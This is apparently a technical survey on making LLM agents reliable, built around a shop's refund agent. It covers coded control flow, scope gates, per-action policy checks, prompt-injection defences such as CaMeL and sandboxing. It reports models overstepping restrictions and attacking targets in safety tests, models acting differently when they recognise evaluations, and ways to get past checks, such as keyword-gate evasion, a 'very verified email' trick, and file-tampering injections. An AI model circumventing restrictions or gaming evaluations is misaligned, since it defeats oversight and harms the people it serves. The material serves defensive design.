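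In the same test, the rate rose instead for OpenAI's models, from 0% for GPT-5.5 to 7% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 32% for GPT-6 Astra. GPT-5.5 may also be less restrained than its score suggests. When it stopped short of an attack, its reasoning mostly cited practical obstacles, whereas Opus 5.5 and Mythos 5.1 mostly cited harm or the scope of the task. GPT-5.5 might therefore have gone further if the attack had been easier.

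Models may also behave differently when they recognise a test. The newer Claude models often identified the challenges as a test of their conduct, and Järviniemi and colleagues could not tell how much of the improvement came from this. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) describes a disagreement between Anthropic and AISI over whether better training or test awareness explains the improvement. The problem may be growing. Anthropic found that test awareness influenced the model's choices in 43% of audit transcripts for Mythos 5.2, up from 35% for Mythos 5.1, as cheema (2026) notes in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*.

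For GPT-6 Astra, the bias may be in the opposite direction. In 89% of its runs, its reasoning included the correct statement that its tool results were fabricated. It might have been more careful if it had taken the targets for real people.

OpenAI has evidence that models can behave worse in tests than in real use. Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, compared how six models handled warnings, restrictions and obstacles in safety tests and in similar production situations. All six did better in production. Telling a model that it was being tested made no significant difference, but telling it the test's purpose changed the results substantially, for better or worse depending on whether the description was correct. Recognising a test therefore does not necessarily make a model behave better, and AISI's low rates for newer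 Claude models may be closer to the truth than its caveat suggests.

Anthropic's monitoring also suggests that circumvention is rare in practice. *Reckless Agentic Behavior*, a summary of the company's safety documentation for Claude Mythos Preview, reports that fewer than 0.01% of completions involved circumventing restrictions. A completion is a single output from the model, and a long task may need hundreds. At 500 completions per task, up to 5% of tasks could include an incident, although the true figure could be far lower.

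After studying its cybersecurity incidents, Anthropic concluded that such behaviour was unlikely in ordinary use, where nobody instructs Claude to carry out a cyberattack. The models in those incidents kept working on the exercise they had been given, and some tried to end the task. Anthropic's conclusion seems fair for the most serious cases. However, the October disclosure covered internal use as well as evaluations, so milder overstepping also happens outside tests.

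For the shop, the differences between models may matter more than any single rate. If its refund limit exists only in the prompt, changing the model changes how well the limit works, and AISI's figures suggest that it could work better or worse. The shop would have to measure it again after each change.

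## Control flow written in code

A builder can make a system less dependent on the choice of model by leaving fewer decisions to it. Control flow is the order of steps in a program and the conditions for moving from one to the next. In the shop's agent, the model's output largely determines the control flow, because the loop runs a tool or stops depending on each output. A programmer can instead write the steps as ordinary code and call the model only for work that needs language or judgement.

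*LLM-as-Code* (Qi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a job that fetches eight web pages, summarises each one and writes a report. A model in charge of the job might fetch the first page twice or skip the fifth. A three-line loop in code visits every page once and calls the model for each summary, so it produces all eight summaries, though they may still be poor.

### A scope check in front of the model

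Code can also determine whether to call the model at all. Sahakyan builds a small assistant that should answer questions about a tutorial on LangGraph, a software library for agent workflows, and decline everything else. The program is a state graph. Its nodes are functions that read and update a shared record called the state, and its edges determine which function runs next. The state has three fields, each with a declared type: the question (text), whether it is in scope (true or false), and the answer (text, or nothing yet).

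1. The intake node stores the user's question.
2. The scope check puts the question into lower case and searches it for six strings: "langgraph", "state", "nodes", "edges", "workflow" and "agent". If it finds any of them, it sets the scope field to true, and otherwise to false.
3. A routing function reads that field and picks the next node.
4. If the field is true, the answer node sends the question to the model and stores the reply. If it is false, a different node stores a fixed message that the question is outside the tutorial's scope.
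5. Both nodes lead to a final one, which returns the stored answer, and the program ends.

Only one edge leads into the node that calls the model, and it starts at the scope check. The routing function follows that edge only when the scope field is true. The check recalculates the field on every run, so a caller cannot bypass it by submitting a question with the field already set to true. No question can therefore reach the model without passing the check, and a reader can confirm this from a few lines of code.

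### Two questions that break the check

The question "What is the capital of the United States?" has nothing to do with the tutorial, but it passes because "states" contains "state". The prompt in the answer node only instructs the model to answer clearly and concisely, without mentioning the tutorial, so the model will presumably reply "Washington, D.C."

The assistant is meant to answer "How do I add a node?", but the user gets the refusal because the list contains "nodes" and not "node". Adding "node" would let this question through, but it would also admit "What is a lymph node?"

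The check is also easy to get around on purpose. The refusal message suggests asking about "LangGraph workflows, state, or agents", which includes four of the six words that pass the check. A user who wants a poem can therefore get past it by asking for a poem about an agent.

In each case the graph works as designed. It guarantees that the check runs and that the program follows the result, but not that the result is right. It also can't enforce another of Sahakyan's requirements, that the assistant never guess. The model receives no text from the tutorial, so it may guess the answer even to a question that is in scope.

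### Replacing the keywords with a classifier

Sahakyan chose keywords to keep the example transparent and notes that a production system might use a classifier. A classifier trained on real questions would probably handle "node" and "United States" correctly. It would typically score each question, and code would admit those that scored above a threshold.

Using a classifier as the gate makes the gate probabilistic again. A small classifier may return the same score every time for the same question, but nobody can predict which questions it will misjudge. If the classifier is itself a language model, the same question could pass one time and fail the next. The routing stays fixed, since a rejected question still has no path to the model behind the gate.

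A builder can control one of the two error rates. *SCOPE* (2026) describes a gate with an explicit limit on the rate of false rejections, which are in-scope questions that it turns away. With a limit of 5%, the gate should refuse no more than about 50 of every 1,000 in-scope questions on average, if future questions resemble the ones used to set the threshold. The limit does not cover off-topic questions that get in. *Domain Restriction via Multi SAE Layer Transitions* (2026) adds that false rejections may fall unevenly across topics or groups of users, so an acceptable average can hide a group that the assistant regularly turns away.

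None of this matters much in a tutorial, where an unwanted answer about Washington costs a fraction of a cent. But a gate that controls refunds needs a check with a factual answer, such as whether the customer placed the order.

### Checking the output before moving on

Code can also hold the program at a step until the model's output passes a test. The Dual-State Architecture, a design from December 2025, pairs every generation step with a guard function that takes the model's output and returns pass or fail, with an explanation of any failure. If the output fails, the program adds the explanation to the prompt and calls the model again, up to a fixed number of retries.

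The "dual" in the name refers to two separate records, one of what the model has produced and one of which guards have passed. Only a guard's result can change the second record, so the model can't move the program forward by writing "all tests pass".

If each attempt passes independently with probability *p*, all *n* attempts fail with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ. When *p* is 0.5, four attempts all fail about 6% of the time. A workflow of ten such steps would finish about once in 1,000 runs with one attempt per step, about half the time with up to four, and about 99% of the time with up to ten.

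The researcher who proposed the design tested it on three coding tasks with 13 small models, which had between 1.3 and 15 billion parameters. One task was a cache that discards its least recently used item when full. Another was a template engine, which fills in blanks in a text, and the last was a password validator whose rules involved prime numbers. Each model made 50 single attempts per task and 50 runs with a guard and up to three retries. These results show the range:

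| Model | Task | Single attempt | With guard and retries |
|---|---|---|---|
| StarCoder2 (15B) | Password validator | 0% | 66% |
| DeepSeek-Coder (6.7B) | Cache | 48% | 98% |
| Yi-Coder (9B) | Template engine | 56% | 98% |
| Phi4 (14B) | Cache | 100% | 100% |
| Phi4-Mini (3.8B) | Cache | 60% | 58% |
| DeepSeek-Coder (1.3B) | Cache | 0% | 0% |

StarCoder2 improved the most, by 66 percentage points. For models that could reliably follow the output format, the guarded runs took 1.2 to 2.1 times as much computation as a single attempt. Retrying can't help a model that never gets the task right, as the bottom row shows.

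Much of the improvement may come simply from trying again. Four independent attempts with a 56% success rate each would succeed 96% of the time, close to the 98% that Yi-Coder reached. But StarCoder2 failed all 50 of its single attempts. To reach its 66% through four independent attempts, it would have needed a success rate of about 24% on each, which would make 50 failures out of 50 very unlikely. The guard's explanations must therefore have helped StarCoder2.

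*Try Again, Don't Look Back* (Verma, 2026) separated the effect of feedback from that of retrying by comparing retries that included the failed program and its test results with retries that repeated only the original prompt. After up to eight retries, a model with 1.5 billion parameters had solved 68.8% of tasks with feedback and 74.9% without it. At 7 billion parameters, the results were about equal. Models that were shown their failed program often wrote nearly the same one again. The Dual-State design assumes that feedback normally makes the next attempt more likely to pass, but in Verma's tests, retries with test results never did better than plain ones. The guard is still needed to determine when to stop retrying.

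A guard is also only as reliable as its test. In a further experiment on the Dual-State design, each model wrote the tests first and then the code that had to pass them. The best model succeeded in 70% of runs across six tasks but only 14% on a password validator, largely because its tests checked for the wrong results.

### How far this carries to stronger models

The 66-point gain does not carry over to frontier models, which would probably pass all three tasks on the first attempt. A model that already succeeds 98% of the time can gain at most two points.

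Retries still help on harder work. *AlgoVeri* (2026) asked models for programs with proofs of correctness that software could check. Google's Gemini-3 Flash kept improving with further rounds of feedback in two of the proof systems, while GPT-OSS-120B, an open model, gained little after the third or fourth round. *Falsification, Not Exposure* (2026) similarly observes that the evidence that feedback helps comes mainly from stronger models or models trained to use it.

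Feedback sometimes misleads even larger models. *IaC-Guard-V* (2026) had models repair faulty infrastructure code, the files that configure servers and networks. For 3 of 50 files, Anthropic's Sonnet produced a correct repair from a plain prompt but not in the feedback loop, where it overcorrected after its first attempt failed. Most successful repairs came within two attempts, and a third retry added only 2 percentage points on average. A builder can therefore set a low retry limit without losing many successful repairs.

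Retries also suit only output that a program can discard, so it still has to check a refund before issuing it.

### Whole workflows in code

The most informative comparison comes from *Beyond IVR* (Balaji, Mishra and colleagues, 2026), which ran 703 simulated customer-support conversations about online orders, loans and telephone services. One agent received the whole procedure in its prompt, written as if-then statements, along with every tool. For the other agent, code kept track of the current step and supplied only that step's instructions and tools. After each tool call, the code checked the result to select the next step, so a loan application could move to approval only if the tool returned an acceptable risk level.

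The scoring was strict. A conversation scored zero if the agent missed a tool call, added one or made them in the wrong order, and otherwise it scored the share of correct values in the calls. GPT-4o averaged 0.564 with the long prompt and 0.717 with the coded steps. The smaller GPT-4o-mini reached 0.649 with coded steps, better than GPT-4o without them. GPT-4o's scores by type of conversation show where the difference arose:

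| Conversation | Procedure in the prompt | Steps in code |
|---|---|---|
| Everything works | 0.871 | 0.873 |
| A tool fails | 0.511 | 0.857 |
| The customer lacks some information | 0.309 | 0.530 |

When a tool failed or needed information was missing, the prompted agent often carried on, whereas the coded version stopped. GPT-4o performed the same with or without the coded steps when nothing went wrong, so a demonstration in which everything works would not show this difference.

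The models in this test date from 2024, and newer ones may recover better from a failed tool. The researchers work at Observe.AI, which uses the coded design for more than 6,000 customer calls a day, so the company has an interest in the result. *PolicyGuide* (2026) points out that research on such systems has mainly tested whether they execute a workflow faithfully, not whether they prevent policy violations, so a fixed path that works with cooperative customers still needs testing with manipulative ones.

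Qi and colleagues built a program for operating a computer that runs the loop in code and calls a more recent model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, for judgements. It completed 86.8% of tasks in three areas of the OSWorld benchmark, taking at most 15 steps per task. When Sonnet 4.6 controlled the loop itself, it completed 72.1% with up to 100 steps. The 72.1% figure comes from a public leaderboard, and the researchers built their program for these three areas, so some of the gain may come from features other than control flow.

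### Salesforce's Agent Script

Salesforce moved from model-driven control to a mixture of model-driven and coded control. In the earlier version of Agentforce, its platform for building agents, a model made every decision in real time. According to Salesforce, the same workflow could take different routes in testing and in live use, and agents sometimes returned to steps that the customer had already finished. Even a simple exchange took at least three model calls.

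Mui's *Building Enterprise AI Agents That Are Both Autonomous and Reliable* describes a 2025 test in which a Salesforce engineer tried to trick an early refund agent by typing "my very valid and very verified email". The agent accepted this as proof of identity and prepared to issue the refund.

Since February 2026, developers have been able to write such workflows in Agent Script, a language that puts coded rules and instructions for the model in the same file. Salesforce's software converts the file into a graph and runs it, calling the model only at certain points, such as nodes that contain a prompt. In the refund workflow, the graph now goes to identity verification first and continues only after a verification function returns success. The phrase about the verified email no longer works because the model does not decide whether to continue. Someone who has taken over the customer's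 email account might still get through, depending on what the function checks.

Entry into the graph is still probabilistic. Kharrat and van Leuken, product managers at Salesforce, explain that a model matches each message to the part of the agent whose description fits best. Messages that fit nowhere go to a hidden "Off Topic" category, which has no tools. This division of work is sensible because a misrouted message may produce an unhelpful reply but can't skip the identity check before a refund.

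Salesforce's example of a bank transfer extends the idea to the tools themselves. The transfer tool does not appear in the model's list of tools until a variable called validation_passed is true. It starts as false, and code sets it to true only after checking the accounts, the amount, the transfer limit and the balance. Salesforce tells developers never to let the model set such a variable, because the model could then make the tool available just by producing the right output. Developers also need to limit which ordinary code can set these variables. In Sahakyan's example of an approval step for discounts, the program doesn't ask anyone for approval if the state already contains one, so any code that can write to that field can approve a discount.

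Code like this has its own bugs. If nothing sets the variable back to false after a transfer, the tool stays available and the model may call it again. Agent Script also has a block for rules that should run after the model responds, but the platform skips it if the model displays a tool's output directly. Developers who haven't read Salesforce's documentation of this behaviour could reasonably assume that the rules always run. Salesforce advises putting essential rules at the start of the next stage instead.

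Salesforce says the change improves reliability, and a company executive told the trade site Salesforce Ben that 90% consistency is not acceptable in finance or healthcare. Mui gives no figures comparing the old and new versions, so the claim depends on the design and the company's account of its experience.

### A museum guide with one free step

*ORCHESTRA* (Bellver-Soler, Ramos-Varela and colleagues, 2026) describes a stricter arrangement in a prototype museum guide from the Universidad Politécnica de Madrid. When a visitor asks a question aloud, a central program runs speech recognition, checks for toxic language, detects the visitor's emotional tone and searches the museum's records. A language model then writes the reply. After a second toxicity check, the guide speaks the answer if the visitor wants audio.

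The model has a choice only in the step where it writes the reply, when it can call tools for a floor plan, opening hours or a route between rooms. It can't skip the toxicity checks, but they can miss toxic content because they also use a model, Llama Guard 3.

Fixed steps also let the designers plan for failures one at a time. If the emotion detector stops responding, the central program assumes a neutral tone. If the search fails, the guide still answers but warns that its information may be incomplete. Bellver-Soler and colleagues argue that this makes the system easier to audit than a self-directed agent, though they report no measurements comparing the two.

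### What fixed paths cost

The museum guide's designers acknowledge that a new kind of request may need new code because the graph is hard-coded, and that requests that don't fit the standard path get worse service. They also acknowledge that because the steps run one after another, a 30-second recording can take longer to process than visitors now expect.

Older customer-service chatbots had a more severe form of the same weakness. They followed decision trees and, as Kharrat and van Leuken note, failed when a customer's message matched no branch. Mui reports that hard-coded trees break as soon as a customer uses phrasing the designers did not anticipate.

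Adding branches helps only up to a point. Suppose the shop's refund depends on five yes-or-no questions: is the item damaged, did it arrive within 30 days, did the customer pay with a gift card, was the item sent abroad, and was it part of a set? Five questions give 32 combinations of answers, and ten give 1,024. Many combinations lead to the same outcome, so the code doesn't need 1,024 branches, but someone still has to make sure each combination leads to the right one.

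A model can write some of the code. In *Compiled AI* (2026), a model generates the code for a workflow once, in functions of 20 to 50 lines. The code then runs without the model, except for narrow tasks such as extracting fields from an unclear medical note. This reduces the labour and keeps each run predictable, but people still have to check the code, and it covers only the cases that someone thought of when the model wrote it.

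The alternative is to leave some steps open to the model's judgment. Mui suggests asking how much "subjectiveness" each step can tolerate. Checking whether the customer is verified should allow none, while wording a request for the order number can allow a great deal. Qi and colleagues put open-ended work, such as searching a program for security flaws, in a loop where the model chooses each action and code limits the number of steps. They concede that research or brainstorming without a known structure may be better left to the model.

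Suppose a customer writes that the kettle was a gift, that they don't have the order number and that they would rather have a toaster. The shop's graph probably has no branch for this. The code could pass the message to a member of staff, which takes time, or to a model with a wider choice of tools, which brings back some of the unpredictability that the graph removed. Even on a path the programmer foresaw, the model may still supply the order number and the amount, so the code can follow the correct steps and still refund the wrong amount.

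## Checks on each action before it runs

A policy check can catch some wrong refund amounts because it examines the finished tool call before the harness runs it.

### One refund, step by step

Suppose the shop replaces its earlier refund limits with three rules. The order must exist and belong to the customer, a single refund can be at most $50, and a customer can receive at most $100 in refunds a day. The customer with the cracked kettle asks for their $64 back.

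1. The model proposes a typed tool call, meaning one whose arguments have declared types: refund, order 4417, $64.00.
2. Code validates the form of the call. The amount must be a positive number of dollars. Without the word "positive", a refund of −$40 would pass the $50 limit and also lower the customer's total for the day.
3. Code looks up trusted state. It takes the customer's identity from the login, the order from the order database and the day's refunds from the payment records. It takes none of these from the model.
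4. Code evaluates the three rules.
5. Code allows the call, refuses it or escalates it, and tells the model why, so that the model can change its plan.
6. Code logs the call, the facts it looked up, the rule that decided the matter and the result.

Reddy, Challaram and Basu (2026), in *Reason Less, Verify More*, define such a check as a function of the tool's name, its arguments and the state of the database. It calls no model and changes nothing. They show why the check needs to read the database with a task in which a simulated airline customer lies to get a forbidden cancellation. The agent handled this task correctly in all 16 runs with the check, but at most once in 16 runs without it, because it believed the customer.

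The design of a check determines what happens when data is missing or the check itself crashes. *NOMOS* (Yu, Kim and Choi, 2026) distinguishes rules that forbid an action from rules that set a precondition for it. If the order database returns nothing, "refuse a refund if the order belongs to someone else" lets the refund through, while "allow a refund only if the order belongs to this customer" stops it. Reddy and colleagues chose to let a call through if the check crashes, to avoid blocking legitimate work. That is reasonable in a benchmark, but a shop should probably block the refund.

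Under the three rules, a $30 refund for a lamp passes, and the customer's total for the day becomes $30. The $64 kettle refund breaks the $50 rule, so the code escalates it to staff. The kettle did arrive cracked, so the rule delays a refund that the customer deserves.

Suppose that on another day the agent misreads the payment confirmation and keeps requesting a $30 refund for the same lamp. The first three calls pass and bring the total to $90. The fourth would bring it to $120, which is over the daily limit, so the code refuses it. By then the shop has refunded the lamp three times. A rule against refunding the same order twice would stop the loop at the second call. It would also prevent the agent from splitting the kettle refund into two payments of $32, which the three rules allow.

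### Permitted and correct

A customer writes that a $40 toaster arrived broken, but it works. The order exists and belongs to the customer, $40 is below the $50 limit, and the customer has received no other refund that day. The check allows the call, and the shop loses $40.

The refund is permitted because it satisfies every rule, but it is not correct. That depends on whether the toaster is broken, which no database records. The shop could require a photograph, but simple code can confirm only that the customer sent one. A person or another model would have to decide whether it shows a broken toaster.

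The rules still limit the loss to $100 per customer per day, but 50 dishonest customers could take $5,000 in a day. To limit the total loss, the shop needs a limit on the payment account as a whole.

### When two agents act at once

The daily limit has another gap. Suppose a customer has already received $60 today and has two chats open, each asking for a $40 refund. If the two checks run at the same moment, both read a total of $60, calculate a new total of $100, and allow the refund, which brings the customer's actual total to $140.

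Database researchers call this kind of failure write skew. *Provably Auditable and Safe LLM Agents from Human-Authored Ontologies* (Sterling, 2026) gives a larger example in which two agents share a $100,000 budget. One can spend $45,000 and the other $60,000. Each sees only its own part of the state, so both can spend at once, bringing the total to $105,000.

Sterling's design, Agentic Redux, prevents this by not letting agents change the shared state directly. They can only submit proposed changes to a "meta-agent", which, despite its name, decides by using a coded checklist. The checklist consists of invariants, statements that must always be true of the whole system, such as "total spending is at most $100,000". If the meta-agent accepts the $45,000 first, it refuses the $60,000. Each decision adds one entry to a log that nobody can delete from, so an auditor can read the decisions in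 order.

Sterling proves that the invariants hold whatever the agents propose, even when an attack causes the proposal. The proof covers only the design, and Sterling recommends a further layer of monitoring because real software has bugs. As with any coded rule, the system enforces an invariant even if it is badly specified.

The shop can enforce a single daily refund limit without a new architecture. An ordinary database transaction can read the total and add the new refund in one step, so the second chat reads $100, not $60. Sterling's design is more useful where many agents share many rules, as in health-care billing, one of the two fields for which the project includes working code.

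### A governor and three layers

*From Craft to Constitution* (Xu, Wen and colleagues, October 2025) proposes ArbiterOS, which extends the check from tool calls to every step of an agent's work. The paper compares the model to an unreliable processor and puts a deterministic "governor" in charge of it, much as an operating system controls the programs on a computer. After each step, the governor takes back control, checks the proposed transition against its policies and selects what runs next.

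Each step has a type, such as generating text, verifying something or calling a tool, so a policy can require a verification step between any generated text and a payment. The governor also requires the model's output to fit a fixed format, so the model supplies only data, never a command to execute. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that correctly formatted output can still contain a harmful value. A refund request for $6,400 fits the format just as well as one for $64, so a separate step has to check the content.

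Some of those content checks use a model as a judge. A policy can require a stricter check or human review when the judge's confidence falls below a threshold such as 0.8, but this does not catch errors the judge makes with high confidence.

Xu and colleagues also argue that better models will not remove the need for a governor. They illustrate the delay a governor adds with a tool call that takes 400 milliseconds. Verification adds 50 milliseconds and logging adds 10, so the call takes 15% longer. These figures are invented examples from a perspective paper.

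*A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required*, from May 2026, argues for several layers because each needs information that becomes available at a different stage. Its example is a care robot that must visit Rooms 12, 15 and 18 before 15:00, bring water if a resident needs it, and not disturb anyone who is resting.

| Layer | When it checks | What it certifies | In the example |
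|---|---|---|---|
| User | Before observing the world | The plan matches the request, policy and ethical limits | Rejects a plan that leaves out the water |
| Operational | After sensing current conditions | The robot is in conditions for which it has been certified | Blocks Room 15, where a clinical procedure is under way |
| Functional | While the robot moves | Its movements stay within safe limits | Holds its speed down in a dim corridor |

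Each layer's guarantee depends on an assumption, and the guarantee of one layer is the assumption of the next. Each guarantee holds with some probability. If the user layer holds with probability *p*₁, the operational layer with probability *p*₂ given that the user layer holds, and the functional layer with probability *p*₃ given that both hold, then all three hold with probability *p*₁*p*₂*p*₃. If each of these probabilities is 90%, the result is about 73%. If a builder has only measured each layer separately, the probability that all three hold could be as low as the sum of the three measured probabilities minus 2, which is 70% when each is 90%.

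Those figures are hard to find. The paper lists as open problems how to estimate them from runs whose steps depend on each other and how to keep them valid when conditions change after deployment. The functional layer also has no obvious equivalent for a refund, because a refund involves no movement.

ArbiterOS and the three layers are proposals. Agentic Redux has proofs and code, but these show which actions the design permits, not how much work agents complete under it. Other researchers have measured task completion under simpler checks.

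### Where checks improve the work

Three groups tested checks on τ²-bench, a set of simulated customer-service tasks with written policies. In its airline tasks, the tools carry out any well-formed request, even if the policy forbids it. In the runs that Reddy and colleagues studied, 78% of failures left the database in the wrong state without any tool reporting an error.

Reddy and colleagues wrote four checks by hand. Yu and colleagues built NOMOS, a program that uses a model to turn a written policy into coded rules and then enforces them without one. *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (Palumbo, Choudhary and colleagues, 2026) describes FORGE, which also records which earlier messages and results may have influenced each action. FORGE can therefore enforce a rule that blocks an email only if both a secret file and an untrusted document could have affected it.

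| Check | Agent's model | Tasks | Success without | Success with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reddy and colleagues | GPT-4o-mini | Airline | 29.6% | 42.0% |
| Reddy and colleagues | GPT-5.2 | Airline | 61.2% | 71.6% |
| Yu and colleagues | Gemma 4 (26B) | Airline | 39.2% | 47.6% |
| Yu and colleagues | Gemma 4 (26B) | Retail | 52.4% | 50.2% |
| Palumbo and colleagues | Average of three | Airline | 74.7% | 81.5% |
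| Palumbo and colleagues | Average of three | Retail | 86.3% | 87.4% |

The three models in the last two rows are Claude Opus 4.5, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Gemini did slightly worse with the airline checks, but the other two improved.

Checks help in the airline tasks because a forbidden change usually ruins the final result. Blocking the change gives the agent another chance to find a permitted solution, although one agent in Reddy and colleagues' tests kept repeating the refused request. Checks add little in the retail tasks because the retail tools already enforce many of their own rules. A builder should therefore find out what the existing tools refuse before writing more checks.

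Some of these gains are uncertain. Yu and colleagues' airline gain on single attempts could be due to chance, though their gains on repeated attempts are more certain. Reddy and colleagues did not test whether a more forceful prompt would have achieved the same improvement. The drop in violations is much clearer. With NOMOS, the share of airline changes that broke the policy fell from 66.3% to 2.6%. The agent also made only a third as many changes, because the code refused 226 attempts.

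### The price of stopping attacks

The best-known design for stopping prompt injection is CaMeL, which Google DeepMind published in 2025. As *CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) describes it, one model sees only the user's request and writes a short program to carry it out. A different model reads untrusted material, such as emails, but has no tools and can only return values. Ordinary software runs the program and labels every value with its source and who may read it.

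Suppose a user asks the agent to find Bob's address in a chat channel and send Bob a message. An attacker who posts in the channel can't add a step to the program, because the model that wrote it never reads the channel. The attacker can still trick the reading model into returning a false address, so CaMeL checks each tool call against a policy before running it. The policy can block sending anything to an address that came from an untrusted source, or setting a password that did not come from the user.

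In its main reported result, CaMeL completed 77% of the tasks in AgentDojo, a benchmark for prompt injection, compared with 84% for an unprotected agent. Yu and colleagues report that the drop in completion rate ranged from 3 to 32 percentage points across six model configurations. Garby, Gordon and Sands reran CaMeL on AgentDojo's banking tasks in *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026). With the policy checks on, it blocked every attack but completed only 18 of 48 runs (37.5%) with each of two models, about half its success rate with the checks off.

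Later systems also differ widely in how much task success they lose on AgentDojo. *Where Agent Defenses Fail* (2026) reports results for Progent, which has a model write rules about tools and arguments for each request. The table gives the task success rate without attacks and the share of attacks that succeed.

| Defence | Task success without and with | Attack success without and with |
|---|---|---|
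| Progent | 79.4% → 76.3% | 39.9% → 1.0% |
| NOMOS, banking tasks only | 79.2% → 70.8% | 46.5% → 0.0% |
| FORGE, rules on each action's target | 83.7% → 62.5% | 14.1% → 0.9% |
| FORGE, stricter information-flow rules | 83.7% → 33.2% | 14.1% → 0.6% |

The rows use different models and attacks, so they can't be used to rank the defences. When Yu and colleagues ran Progent on their own banking set-up, task success fell by 16.7 points instead of 3, and 5.6% of attacks still succeeded. The two FORGE rows can be compared with each other. The stricter rules lowered task success by another 29 points and stopped hardly any more attacks.

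These checks hinder an agent mainly by refusing legitimate work, not by slowing it down, since FORGE typically reaches a decision in under a millisecond. Some legitimate tasks look just like attacks. For example, a user might ask the agent to pay a bill in a file, when the account number appears only in that file. An attacker who can edit the file could insert a different number, so NOMOS blocks the payment even when the bill is real.

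The shop's refunds are more like the airline tasks than the bill in the file, because the shop has its own record of the order and the price paid. Its checks will probably have few drawbacks. The drawbacks would be much greater for an assistant that pays invoices from an inbox.

### What to fall back on

Control engineers have long used a similar arrangement for machines. In the Simplex architecture, which Lui Sha and colleagues developed in the 1990s, a complex controller normally runs the machine because it performs better, while a simple, thoroughly verified controller stands by. A monitor tracks the machine's state and switches to the simple controller before the machine reaches a state from which that controller couldn't recover. A drone's complex controller might fly an efficient route through wind, while the simple one can only level the drone and land it.

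This lets engineers use a controller they can't fully verify, just as policy checks let builders use a model they can't fully predict. But a policy check provides only the monitor. It can block a refund, and something else then has to deal with the customer.

The equivalent of landing the drone is less obvious for an office agent. *CASEL* (2026) lists six options for a proposed action: run it, verify it first, try it in a sandbox, ask the user to clarify, ask for approval, or abstain. It weighs the expected loss from the action against the computation required and the interruption to people.

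Abstaining is often safe, but not always. Nikolaou and colleagues describe an agent that must disconnect infected computers from the network. Doing nothing would help the attacker. Stopping halfway can also cause harm, for instance if the shop's agent has cancelled an order but not yet refunded the payment.

A reasonable fallback for the shop is a short piece of code that records the claim with its date, leaves the payment untouched, sends the customer a fixed message and puts the case in a queue for staff. Recording the date keeps the customer from missing the 30-day limit because of a slow reply. This code comes closer to being the simple controller than the staff member who later decides the case, because people are slow and make mistakes. The shop can also test the code completely without a language model.

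### Missing, mistaken and unwritable rules

The main weakness of policy checks is that they enforce only what the people who wrote them foresaw and could express. Palumbo and colleagues say their guarantee does not cover an unsafe action that the policy permits. In *Bounded Agents* (2026), 18 of 609 attacks succeeded despite enforcement, four of them because a rule was missing. With NOMOS, 40 violations remained in the retail tasks. Just over half were violations of two policy clauses that had never been turned into rules, one of them about where a refund may be sent.

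Rules can also permit something close to what they were meant to prevent. NOMOS blocked every payment to the attacker's account in the banking tasks. In 8 of 288 attacked runs, the agent sent the money the attacker had asked for, but to someone the user had paid before, which the policy allowed.

Other rules are wrong. One of Reddy and colleagues' four checks, on baggage charges, blocked 42 calls, only two of them correctly. Their check on cancellations was right all 161 times and produced nearly all of the improvement. An average over several checks can therefore hide one that mostly blocks legitimate calls.

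Having a model write the rules saves labour but can introduce mistakes. Yu and colleagues' model turned an instruction to "authenticate the user" before any action into a rule that blocked every tool until the user had logged in, including the two tools that perform the login. For a telephone company, the instruction was to check that a bill was overdue before requesting payment, but the model wrote a rule against requesting payment while a bill was overdue. That rule would have blocked 47 of the 49 payment requests in successful past conversations.

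Simple code found the login problem by checking whether a rule blocked the tool needed to satisfy it. Such tests repaired or rejected 37% of the model's proposed airline rules and 13% of its retail rules. The payment rule passed them because its structure was sound. Yu and colleagues caught it by replaying old conversations and counting the actions it would have refused. The shop could do the same with last month's refunds before it turns on a new rule.

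Checking calls one at a time can't enforce some requirements, such as "every complaint must receive a reply", because no individual call breaks them. Nikolaou and colleagues instead examine the agent's whole program before it starts, including every branch it might take. They wrote seven faulty plans for a security team, such as one that opened an incident ticket and never resolved it. Their system caught all seven, and a simplified version of CaMeL caught one. They chose faults that CaMeL's rules can't express, so the test shows a difference in what the two systems can check, not how often such faults occur. The method also needs a complete plan in advance, and an agent that chooses each step based on the last result doesn't have one.

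Other requirements can't become coded rules. Reddy and colleagues limit their method to policies that code can decide from the call and the current records, which excludes those that need legal interpretation or human judgement. Garby and colleagues' system stopped all but two of 1,296 attacks. In both successful attacks, the user had told the agent to pay whatever a file said, and the attacker had changed the file. Similar cases remained in the results of three other systems, and Garby and colleagues regard them as a limit of any defence that tracks only where data came from. The $40 toaster refund is a similar case, because the fact needed to decide it isn't in the records.

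A check also covers only the calls that pass through it. FORGE makes no guarantee about code that an agent writes and runs if that code opens its own network connection. To control such connections, the shop would need to restrict the environment where the code runs.

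## Limits on files, credentials and networks

Suppose the shop asks its agent which products customers return most often. The agent writes a short program to count the refunds and sends it to the harness to run. A policy check receives this as a single tool call and can't easily determine what the program will do. The operating system can still limit the program, because the program must go through it every time it opens a file or a network connection.

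### How the environment restricts a program

In a process sandbox, the operating system stops a program from opening any file or connection outside the limits the builder has chosen. Any other program that the sandboxed program starts inherits those limits. Sandboxed programs still share the computer's kernel, the core of the operating system, so a flaw in the kernel could let a program escape. A container gives a program its own set of files and hides the other programs on the computer, but it usually shares the kernel too.

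A virtual machine has its own kernel, so a program that took control of that kernel would still have to get past the hypervisor, the software that runs the virtual machine on the real computer. Anthropic's *Choose a sandbox environment* describes a dedicated virtual machine as having the strongest separation of the options it compares and taking the most work to set up.

Builders can mount folders from the real computer, making them available inside the isolated environment. Cowork, Anthropic's desktop agent for office work, can mount a folder as read-only, as read-write, or as read-write without deletion. The no-delete mode stops an agent from deleting files while tidying a folder, but the agent can still overwrite them.

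Credentials are the passwords, keys and access tokens that let a program use a service. An access token works like a password and is unrelated to the tokens a model writes. A scoped credential allows only certain actions, such as reading orders.

To control outbound traffic (egress), the builder gives the sandbox a single route to the network, through a proxy. The proxy is a relay program that runs outside the sandbox and checks each destination against an allowlist of approved addresses.

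For the returns report, the shop could mount a read-only copy of its order records with names and addresses removed, provide an empty folder for the result, and allow no network access. If these limits hold, the program can do little worse than produce a wrong report.

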